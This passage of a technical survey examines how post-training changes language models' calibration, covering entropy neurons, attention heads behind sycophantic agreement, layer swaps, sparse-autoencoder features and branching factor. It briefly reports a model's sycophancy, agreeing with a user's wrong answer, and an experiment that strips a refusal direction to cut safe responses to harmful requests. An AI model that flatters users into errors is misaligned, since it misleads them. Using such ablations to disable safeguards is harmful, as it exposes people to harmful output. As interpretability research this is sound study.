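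*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests that the size of compensation differs between base and tuned models. Across several model families, the same neurons compensated for the ablation in both versions. On the paper's scale, one neuron contributed 1.65 in the base model and 3.00 in the tuned model, and another contributed 0.30 and 1.78. In one family, the paper attributes the base model's smaller values to a weaker overall preference for its answer, so the neurons' share of the total may have changed less than these numbers imply.

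### Entropy neurons also restrain copying

Copy-suppression heads aren't the only components that counteract copying. In its tests with false statements, *Context Copying Modulation* also recorded which way the answers switched after ablation of entropy neurons. A model can answer from memory, copy the false statement, or do neither. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, ablating 12 entropy neurons had these effects:

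| Original answer | Switched to copying after ablation of entropy neurons | After ablation of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

These neurons therefore suppress copying more than random neurons do, but they seldom determine the answer. The equivalent of the 2.5% figure was 6.2% in Llama 3 8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia 1.4B.

In all these tests, the models chose their most likely token at every step, so rescaling the logits alone couldn't have changed any answer. For answers to change, some tokens' logits must have shifted relative to others. LayerNorm's offset could cause such a shift in GPT-2, but Llama 3 8B has no such offset and still shows the largest effect. Some of its entropy neurons must therefore slightly favour particular tokens, at least when the leading answers are close. The paper didn't measure calibration or test tuned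 models, but Kuleshova and colleagues found that induction heads still activate entropy neurons after tuning, so that link between copying and confidence remains.

### The same heads, with a different strength

The closest evidence on what tuning does to attention heads comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) selected MMLU questions that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly by itself but gets wrong when the user states a wrong answer. They ran the model with the user's opinion, replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion, and measured how far the logits moved back towards the right answer. An effect of 0.1 means that the replacement undoes a tenth of the shift caused by the opinion.

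Two groups of heads emerged. Opinion heads, in the first 17 layers, carry the user's stated answer to the position where the model will reply. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, bring in whichever answer the model finally gives, and Chen and colleagues identified them by swapping the letters of two options, with no opinion in the prompt. They then repeated both experiments on the base model:

| | Opinion heads | Retrieval heads |
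|---|---|---|
| Among the ten strongest in both models | 7 | 9 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Llama 3.1 8B has 544 heads in the first 17 layers, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. Tuning therefore kept most of the heads in both groups, but more than doubled the average effect of the opinion heads. Comparing only which heads are on the lists would have missed that increase. Likewise, the overlap among entropy neurons in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* doesn't rule out a large change in how strongly they act.

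The doubling probably overstates the typical change. Chen and colleagues averaged over the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours heads whose effect happened to grow. Across all heads in the first 17 layers, the slope of the tuned effects against the base effects was 1.33, which suggests growth of about a third. Noise in the base model's values would make that slope too low, so the true growth may lie between a third and a doubling. Only the tuned model received a chat template, so the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of prompt format.

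The effects are also shares of a total. If a stated opinion changed the gap between two logits by 8 in the base model and by 4 in the tuned model, a head with the average effects would account for 0.41 logits of that change in the base model and 0.46 in the tuned model. Its share would more than double, though its contribution in logits would hardly change.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so none of this shows that stronger opinion heads harm it. The heads could produce confident mistakes when a user states a wrong answer. But standard MMLU prompts contain no opinion, so the heads can't easily explain the overconfidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU. Ablating any one of the ten opinion heads in the tuned model lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6%.

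Base and tuned models also share heads in some other cases. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent which task a prompt calls for, in the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Base and tuned models largely shared these heads, with comparable effects, but the base models had fewer of them for most tasks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that, across 15 checkpoints, how much the heads it studied attended to a letter suggested in the prompt tracked how often the model followed the suggestion. Most of that relationship came from the difference between base and tuned models. Among the ten tuned checkpoints alone, it was weaker and could be due to chance.

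Training for reasoning does not always follow this pattern. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared a small Qwen math model before and after several kinds of post-training, and found that some heads that mattered little in the base model had become important. Supervised training and distillation produced far more of these heads than reinforcement learning did. A comparison of copy suppression before and after tuning should therefore search every head in the tuned model, not just those found to suppress copying in the base model.

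Chen and colleagues also found heads in tuned Llama 3.1 8B that resemble copy-suppression heads. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, a partly different set of heads helped make the model abandon its correct answer. Several of these heads encoded that answer, which suggests that they suppress a token the model has already written. But they act well before the model's answer is ready for output, whereas L10H7 lowers logits directly. Chen and colleagues didn't look for these heads in the base model.

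A direct test of copy suppression could start by computing, from the weights of the base and tuned models, how reliably each head attends to the token being predicted and lowers that token's logit. Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of pretraining into the early checkpoint, which recovered 35% to 68% of the later improvement on their task. Copying a base model's copy-suppression head into its tuned version, and measuring ECE before and after, would show whether changes in that head's weights had worsened the tuned model's calibration. If ECE stayed the same, the head might still act differently because earlier layers now give it different predictions to suppress.

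## What model diffing finds in the late layers

Researchers first identified entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons and copy-suppression heads in base models, so a comparison limited to these components could miss changes that post-training makes elsewhere. Model diffing can also compare whole layers, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which neuron or head is responsible for a change. The main methods are layerwise decoding, weight swaps and feature comparison.

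Layerwise decoding reads a prediction from every layer. The logit lens takes the residual stream after, say, layer 20, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding as if no layers followed, and converts the result into probabilities. The tuned lens adds a correction trained separately for each layer. Both readouts can be misleading, because an earlier layer may hold information in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode properly.

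Weight swaps move a block of weights from one model into the other. The two models share an architecture, so the hybrid runs without further training, and any change in its output comes from the swapped block.

Feature comparison breaks activations down into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of them. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, which helps find features that only one of them uses.

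### Confidence correction in the last layers

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU after each layer. In all four of the 32-layer models they tested, ECE rose in the later layers and then fell just before the output.

| Model | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|
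| Phi-2 | Layer 26 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

In Llama 3 8B, accuracy hardly changes after layer 17, so the fall in ECE more than ten layers later must come mainly from a change in confidence. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase. Entropy neurons in the last layer can't account for all of the fall, because it starts before that layer. Similar neurons a few layers earlier, like those Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2 Medium, might contribute.

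Joshi and colleagues also removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of directions with the smallest singular values from Phi-2's unembedding. These include the null space that entropy neurons write into. Accuracy stayed about the same, and ECE sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell slightly. This is weak evidence against entropy neurons, because removing these directions doesn't change the divisor in the final normalisation.

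To find out what the correction phase adds to the residual stream, they averaged the changes made by Phi-2's last three layers, after scaling each change to length 1:

c = (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁) ÷ 3, where cᵢ = (stream after layer i − stream after layer i−1) ÷ length of that difference

Adding a small multiple of c to Phi-2's residual stream lowered ECE without harming accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions in MMLU also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the method gave no consistent improvement in Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral. Even in Phi-2, the effect may not be specific to c, because any vector that lengthens the residual stream without boosting the leading token lowers confidence through the normalisation. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length.

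Joshi and colleagues did not compare base models with tuned versions, but repeating their layer-by-layer measurements on both could show where tuning changes calibration. Suppose a base model's ECE peaks at 0.20 in layer 28 and ends at 0.06, while the tuned model's ends at 0.17. If the tuned model's ECE also peaked at 0.20, tuning would have weakened the late correction. If it peaked at 0.31 and then fell by 0.14, as in the base model, the extra overconfidence would come from earlier layers and the correction would be intact.

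### Tuned models settle on a prediction later

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, a preprint from May 2026, compared base and tuned models layer by layer, though not for calibration. The convergence gap measures how far a layer's prediction is from the same model's final prediction:

gap at a layer = Σ layer's probability × ln(layer's probability ÷ final probability)

This is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The following example uses the earlier vocabulary of three tokens:

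| | A | B | C | Convergence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction of both models | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0 |
| Base model, a few layers earlier | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.04 nats |
| Tuned model, a few layers earlier | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.58 nats |

Zhou studied six pairs of base and tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In each pair, the tuned model converged on its final prediction later in the network than the base model did.

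Tuned models usually end with more confident predictions, which could make their earlier layers look further from the final prediction. Zhou therefore matched tokens from the two models on final confidence, final entropy and the margin between the two leading tokens. After matching, the late layers' gap from the final prediction was still larger in tuned models, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. Two checks that don't use the final prediction supported this result. Tuned models' predictions changed more from one late layer to the next, and their top token changed about 0.2 times more often before the output.

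The convergence gap does not measure overconfidence, because it differs between the models even when their final confidence is matched. In the example, both models give A a final probability of 84%. If A is right 84% of the time in such cases, both are well calibrated, even though the tuned model's gap is 0.54 nats larger. The gap is also calculated without checking which answers are right. Zhou lists calibration among the behaviours that future work should test against the gap.

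There could still be an indirect link. If base models correct their confidence in the last few layers, a tuned model that settles on a prediction later may have fewer layers left to do so. This is only a guess, but measuring ECE at each layer of a base model and its tuned version would test it.

The chat template accounts for much of the difference between the tuned and base models' late gaps. In four of the pairs, Zhou had the tuned model write a continuation and fed the same tokens to both models. Without matching on final confidence, the tuned models' late gap exceeded the base models' by 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 nats without it. With matching, the differences were 0.548 and 0.202 nats. When the base models wrote the text instead, the matched difference with the template was only 0.025 nats.

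Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect on the timing of predictions. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) used the logit lens to follow entropy through the layers on mathematics problems. In the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

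The entropy at the output affects calibration, and it is a separate measurement from the layer at which entropy falls. A late fall in entropy isn't necessarily a fault. Meng and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem from the base Qwen model and sorted them by how late entropy fell, averaged over the tokens of each answer. Accuracy rose from 17% in the group where entropy fell earliest to 41% in the group where it fell latest. Timing only weakly predicted whether a single answer was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* found that, across five models, the probability of the final token changes similarly through the layers for certain and uncertain outputs.

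### What happens when late layers change places

To find out which layers cause the later settling, Zhou swapped MLPs between the base and tuned models. Each swap covered an early, middle or late window of about 40% of the layers, and the windows overlap (layers 0–12, 9–21 and 19–31 in Llama 3.1 8B). The figures below are the changes in the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, averaged over five model pairs. Zhou left out DeepSeek because its layers send different tokens to different MLPs, which makes a swap harder to interpret.

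| Swap | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late window had the largest effect in both directions. The effect had the same sign in all five families but varied in size. Late tuned MLPs raised the gap by 0.61 nats in Gemma but only 0.12 in Mistral. As a control, Zhou replaced the effect of the late swap with random changes of matched size. These raised the gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real swap in the same experiment, so an arbitrary disturbance near the output isn't enough to produce the effect.

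A follow-up that varied the position and width of the window gave a weaker result. Late tuned MLPs raised the base model's gap by 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.189, so the true effect may be zero. The reverse swap, which put late base MLPs into the tuned model, still lowered the gap by 0.625 nats. But base MLPs from a narrower window just before the late one also lowered it, by 0.384 nats. Late MLPs clearly matter for the timing of the tuned model's predictions, but they may not be enough to reproduce that timing in a base model, and the effect does not begin sharply at the late window.

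These hybrids could also help test what causes overconfidence. The late window includes the last layer, so the swap carries over all the weights of the entropy neurons, not just their output weights. If swapping in the base model's late MLPs lowered the tuned model's ECE on MMLU, the changed late weights would be part of the cause.

Gemma 3 4B would be a good model to start with. Its ECE rose the most of any model that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, and Zhou found that the tuned model could still answer MMLU questions about as well after its late MLPs were replaced with the base model's (29 of 60 right, down from 31). Measuring ECE reliably would require more than 60 questions. The swap also removes much else that the model learned in tuning. On prompts that call for the style of an assistant, a blind judge preferred the unmodified model's answer in 94.7% of comparisons. If the swap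 lowered ECE, it would therefore show where the problem lies but would not be a practical fix.

### Late changes depend on earlier layers

A companion study, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026), examined why a late block might work in one model and not in the other. Zhou cut each network in five pairs of models, including the larger Qwen2.5 32B, at about 60% of its depth and ran all four combinations of base or tuned lower layers with base or tuned upper layers. This time the swap included attention heads as well as MLPs.

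At the first token where the base and tuned models disagree, Zhou subtracted the logit of the base model's preferred token from the logit of the tuned model's preferred token. Replacing the base model's upper layers with tuned ones raised this margin by 0.759 logits when the lower layers were from the base model and by 2.439 when they were from the tuned model. The odds in favour of the tuned model's token roughly doubled in the first case and rose more than elevenfold in the second. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depends on the lower layers also being tuned.

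How much the upper layers' effect depends on the tuned lower layers varies with the kind of training. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its upper layers raised the margin about as much on the base model's lower layers (3.43 logits) as on its own (3.28). For the Tülu 3 models, which start from the same base model, the difference between the two effects was 0.46 logits after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model. Each stage builds on the previous one, so these figures show how the dependence accumulated in one recipe, not what each method does by itself.

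A controlled experiment by Zhou helps explain the variation. Zhou fine-tuned models to give the same answers in the same formats, such as plain text or JSON, and changed only whether the prompt requested the format with ordinary instructions or with meaningless codes that the model had to learn. With the codes, the late layers depended more on their own model's lower layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, plausibly because the lower layers had to learn what each code meant before the late layers could use it.

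A margin at a point of disagreement shows which of two tokens gains, not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The companion study still affects how to interpret a calibration test. Even if late tuned layers left a base model's ECE unchanged, they might cause overconfidence in the tuned model, where they receive different input, so the test must swap layers in both directions. The effect still depended on the input, by 0.34 logits, when Zhou swapped only the final block, which contains the entropy neurons. This result applies to the block as a whole, but the effect of the entropy neurons might also change with their input, even if their weights stay nearly the same.

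Weight swaps of this kind can also miss changes to the final normalisation and unembedding, because all four combinations in the main analysis used the tuned model's versions of both. If tuning raised confidence by enlarging the scale of either one, a separate swap of the normalisation scale and the unembedding would reveal it, but swapping the blocks before them would not.

### Old features in new contexts

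Feature comparisons also suggest that tuning mostly affects when a model's existing features activate. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them to the tuned versions. The share of activation variation that the SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed from base to tuned. The base model's features therefore still describe the tuned model fairly well.

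That could just mean that the two models have nearly the same activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at tokens in web text where the activations differed substantially, about 13–17% of the total. The SAEs' reconstructions were still closer to the tuned model's activations than the base model's activations were. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

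Refusal in Gemma 2 2B provides a causal example. The researchers used the base model's dictionary to pick, separately for the base and tuned models, the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists, so tuning had changed which features responded most to harmful requests. The researchers then combined the tuned model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the tuned model's activations, which lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 features lowered it only to about 70%.

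Confidence could change in the same way, but this study doesn't test that. The features that Galichin and colleagues review from other work concern tool use, apologies, refusal, misaligned "personas" and backtracking during reasoning. Backtracking is the most closely related to confidence because it may reflect uncertainty, but it isn't a measure of calibration. Crosscoder studies have reported features for tool use and apologies that seem specific to tuned models, although an early version of the method produced some false differences. These studies were designed to explain other behaviour, so they don't rule out a confidence feature.

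These SAEs could not have detected the output of the entropy neurons in the earlier comparisons. Galichin and colleagues trained the SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each network's depth, but the entropy neurons write to the residual stream in the last layer. Researchers looking for confidence features could either train an SAE close to the output or look in earlier layers for features that predict how active the entropy neurons become.

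### How much two runs of the same training differ

Most comparisons of base and tuned models use one tuned model per base. Repeating the tuning with a different random seed would produce a different model, so part of any difference from the base may be due to chance. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how large that part can be.

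Researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B several times each with SFT, DPO and GRPO (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm). For each resulting model, they recorded which SAE features in layers 14 and 22 were active together on 500 pieces of text, and listed the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of links on either model's list that aren't on both.

| Training | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
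|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

For SFT, these distances mean that about 300 of the 10,000 links differ from the base, and about 180 differ between two runs. SFT therefore has a detectable effect, but the difference between runs is more than half as large as the difference from the base. For DPO, the numbers are about 170 and 160, so a study with only one DPO run could easily attribute chance differences to preference training. The model trained with GRPO did improve at its task, but this measure couldn't separate the change inside it from the variation between runs.

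A diff needs other controls besides repeated runs. The links were concentrated on a few features both in a model trained with GRPO and in the base model, so the concentration can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. In the base model, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.7% of the total weight. Rebuilding the links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as changing the seed did. Chen, Le and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier finding that DPO's effect grew with the number of steps, which came from an analysis that mixed GPU types.

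By this standard, the small changes in entropy neurons reported in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* are hard to judge, because outsiders can't repeat Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 to see how much the neurons would vary. For Zhou's late swaps, results across model families partly substitute for repeated training, since the swaps moved the gap in the same direction in models from five families. If the direction were random in each family, all five would match the expected direction one time in 32. Zhou's control with random changes tests whether any disturbance of similar size would have the same effect, not how much results vary between training runs.

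Repeating a small tuning run takes little compute, but small runs may not represent chat tuning. Chen, Le and colleagues used only 900 examples of function calling for SFT. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong, constant bias in the activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the bias. A study of calibration should therefore use varied instruction data, or it may find a change that released chat models don't share.

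Chen, Le and colleagues' test treats the base model as if it were another run. With four tuned runs, the base is one of five models, so it has a 20% chance of being the odd one out. A larger difference wouldn't lower that probability, and reaching 5% by this method alone would take 19 tuned runs.

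## Whether tuning changes the contexts a model writes itself into

Tuning could make a model more confident without altering the components that regulate confidence. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output. If tuning teaches a model to open its replies with "Sure! Here is", the words that follow are easy to predict, and the base model might be just as confident about them if given the same opening. If this contextual explanation is right, entropy neurons and copy-suppression heads work as they did before tuning, and the tuned model is more confident because the text it writes makes the next token easier to predict.

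### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how predictable a model's own text is. They used the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per generated token:

branching factor = exp( total entropy of the response ÷ number of tokens )

A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the entropy of 0.52 nats gives a branching factor of 1.7, and the entropy of 0.91 nats at temperature 2 gives 2.5.

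Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt, mainly from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included MMLU questions with worked reasoning, news articles and stories. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in tuned models than in base models. The difference was largest at the start of the response, where the branching factor could fall from 12 in the base model to 1.2 in the tuned model. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely openings (12⁵), and the tuned model two or three (1.2⁵).

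Some of this difference may come from the prompt format, because only the tuned models received a chat template. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that chat templates lowered entropy throughout the response, and that even plain-text role markers made responses less diverse. The sampling method also distorts the measure, because Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability at each step. If the probability of one of two possible tokens rises from 85% to 92%, the entropy falls from 0.42 to 0.28 nats, but the measured entropy falls to zero because the second token is discarded.

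The branching factor also tended to fall as a response grew longer, in both base and tuned models. Cao and colleagues, however, had found that base models' predictions become more spread out in long texts. Discarding unlikely tokens may explain the difference, since it stops a model from writing odd words that would make its later predictions more spread out.

To test whether the fall in branching factor depends on the model's own text, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. It stayed lower and fell faster in tuned models than in base models. Because the random tokens had replaced the tuned models' usual openings, stock phrases at the start of a reply can't explain the whole difference.

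### Nudging a base model

The main evidence for the contextual explanation is a "nudging" experiment. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama 3 70B write responses, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller tuned model Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied the next word. Most of these words came early in the response. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on a set of general instructions, and more slowly but still substantially on MMLU.

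Yang and colleagues infer that base models already contain low-entropy continuations, and that tuning mostly steers a model towards the stylistic tokens that lead to them. The experiment shows that a few words can make a base model's later text much more predictable, but not that tuning works only in this way.

The smaller model supplies words exactly where the base model has low confidence, so part of the fall in branching factor is automatic if the calculation counts the smaller model's entropy at those positions. The supplied words may also carry content, especially on MMLU, where a single word can commit the response to a line of reasoning. A useful control would take the words from a small base model instead. If the branching factor fell just as much, assistant style would not explain the fall.

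The contextual explanation must also account for the first token of a reply. The model has written nothing at that point, so a preference for "Sure" must come from changed weights, the template or both. Those weights might have nothing to do with regulating confidence. Tuning could just raise the logits of a few stock openings, and the base model's tendencies would then determine how the reply continues.

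Even a correct explanation of the branching factor would not by itself explain miscalibration. Suppose a base model answers a question with a single token, and the entropy at that token is 1 nat, for a branching factor of 2.7. A tuned model answers in a sentence of ten tokens. It assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers, but the entropy at each of the other nine tokens is only 0.05 nats. Its branching factor is 1.16, although its confidence in the answer, and therefore its calibration, hasn't changed.

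Calibration can also differ when the branching factor barely changes. Yang and colleagues had base and tuned Llama 3.1 8B reason through science and mathematics questions from MMLU at a temperature of 0.6. The branching factors were 1.35 and 1.31, yet the tuned model is much less well calibrated than the base model when it answers MMLU questions directly. The difference in format prevents a strict comparison, but the branching factor is clearly a poor substitute for a calibration test. Yang and colleagues note that a low branching factor may be desirable when a question has only one right answer.

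How much each stage of post-training lowers the branching factor varies by model. On story writing, instruction tuning lowered it by 42% and DPO by 21% in OLMo 2 7B, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13B model. In another set of checkpoints, instruction tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Context can also change a model's stated confidence in a fixed answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models MMLU questions with a proposed answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and repeated this for all four options. They measured confidence in the answer by the same three methods as before: the probability of "true", a percentage, or a phrase. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, which they call an ownership bias.

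| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open-weight models | +15.8 points | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

On MMLU, the bias ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B with phrases. The extra confidence went to right and wrong answers alike, so calibration got worse. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was about 135–243% for answers in the user's turn and 198–315% for answers in the assistant's.

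Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in an answer that came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts its own generation process, as if it would not have given an answer it doubted. But the models had not generated these answers. The researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would hardly ever choose, so the effect must come from how the prompt presents the answer.

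The wording of the prompts may also contribute. The question about confidence refers to "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, and the opening instruction differs slightly. An experiment that changed only the role markers would show how much of the 16 to 27 points comes from them.

The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so the experiment shows that context alone can make a tuned model much more overconfident. It doesn't show that tuning created the bias, because it didn't include base models. It also concerns judgements about an answer already in the text, whereas most calibration results in earlier sections concern the probabilities with which a model chooses an answer.

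A contextual effect could still involve the confidence regulators. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small respond to repeated text, so similar neurons might also respond to an assistant marker or a stock opening. The context would then change the model's confidence through components that tuning had left intact. Testing this would require recording the neurons' activity while moving the answer between the two turns.

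### When the model has written nothing

Multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers provide the clearest evidence against a purely contextual explanation. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, the base and tuned models received the same plain prompt and had written none of it, yet about five-sixths of the average increase in ECE occurred with this prompt.

That part must come from the weights, but not necessarily from the weights of the components that regulate confidence. Tuning might, for example, lead the early layers to represent a plain question as a user's message even without the template, so that the later layers receive the kind of input that normally leads to confident predictions. This explanation would still involve context, but the change would be in how the model interprets the text rather than in what it writes.

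A test on longer answers also suggests that self-written text is not the whole cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the Olmo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They drew 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. Instruction tuning removed an average of 62% of the base model's diversity across 15 tasks.

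Karouzos and colleagues then suppressed the reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on a set of geometry problems, but diversity hardly recovered on any task. They conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights, not the reasoning format.

Removing the reasoning takes away most of what the model writes before it answers, so the result counts against the idea that long reasoning makes answers uniform. However, the model still wrote its own opening words and the rest of its answer, and the empty block was an unfamiliar input. Diversity also doesn't measure calibration, since a well-calibrated model that is right every time should give 16 identical answers.

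### Scoring both models on the same text

To separate the two explanations, researchers can have each model write a set of responses and then run both models over both sets. Every model then predicts the next token after exactly the same earlier tokens. The prompt format should also be the same for both. The average entropies might look like this:

| | Text written by the base model | Text written by the tuned model |
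|---|---|---|
| Base model's entropy | 1.6 nats | 0.9 nats |
| Tuned model's entropy | 1.2 nats | 0.4 nats |

When each model reads its own text, as in ordinary use, entropy falls from 1.6 nats in the base model to 0.4 in the tuned model, and the branching factor falls from 5.0 to 1.5. Giving the base model the tuned model's text accounts for 0.7 of the 1.2 nats, and then switching to the tuned model's weights accounts for the other 0.5. In the reverse order, the change of weights accounts for 0.4 nats and the change of text for 0.8. Context therefore accounts for 58–67% of the fall, depending on the order. The two rows would be identical if only context mattered, and the two columns would be identical if only the direct effect of the weights did.

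Both sets of text are necessary because a model's entropy may be higher on any text that another model wrote. That would raise the base model's entropy on the tuned model's text and make the effect of the weights look too large.

*Sparse but Critical* reports part of this comparison. The researchers took solutions to competition mathematics problems written by tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B and computed both models' predictions at every token. They measured the difference between the predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no tokens in common.

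After reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the difference between the base and tuned models was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. The larger differences were most common near the start of the response. Inserting a small share of the tuned model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse substitution removed it. This fits the contextual explanation well, because a few different token choices lead the two models into different text, while their predictions given the same text are mostly similar.

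After supervised tuning, the predictions differed at many more positions, throughout the response, and the tuned model's entropy was substantially lower than the base model's on the same text. The weights therefore directly affected entropy in this case, although the text came only from the tuned model. In Zhou's replay of identical text, the models still differed in how late they settled on a prediction, but that difference doesn't measure calibration.

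The near-zero differences after reinforcement learning don't show that models stayed calibrated. *Sparse but Critical* classes a divergence below 0.1 as low. If a model chooses between two tokens and its confidence in one rises from 60% to 95%, the divergence between the full distributions before and after is 0.097. One such change at the final answer could make a well-calibrated model badly overconfident, but it would barely affect an average over thousands of reasoning tokens.

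How much each explanation accounts for therefore depends on the measurement. For single-letter answers on MMLU, changed weights account for most of the average increase in ECE and the template for the rest, while self-written text can't contribute. For longer responses, both text and weights contribute to the fall in branching factor, but the published results don't include all four entropies needed to divide the fall between them.

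It is unknown how much of tuning's effect on calibration after worked reasoning comes from changes in the reasoning the model writes, and how much from changes in the confidence it assigns given the same reasoning. To test this, researchers could have the base and tuned models each write out their reasoning on the same questions, stopping just before the answer, and then have both models assign probabilities to the answer letters after each piece of reasoning. They would need to compute accuracy as well as confidence for all four combinations of model and reasoning source, since the tuned model's reasoning may lead to the right answer more often, which would justify some of the extra confidence.

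## Internal signals of correctness and the components that state confidence in words

Users of a chat model rarely see its token probabilities, but they can ask it to state its confidence. Researchers can also estimate from its activations whether an answer is right. These three measures can disagree about the same answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. When asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, the model answered York instead of Glasgow, the correct answer, and stated a confidence of 85%. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, estimated a 66% chance that the model's answer was correct.

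Token probabilities can be much worse calibrated than stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three models on competition mathematics and found an expected calibration error of 0.68 to 0.75 for the probability of the answer and 0.15 to 0.36 for the stated confidence. This is probably because the final answer mostly repeats the last line of the written solution, so its tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the solution is right.

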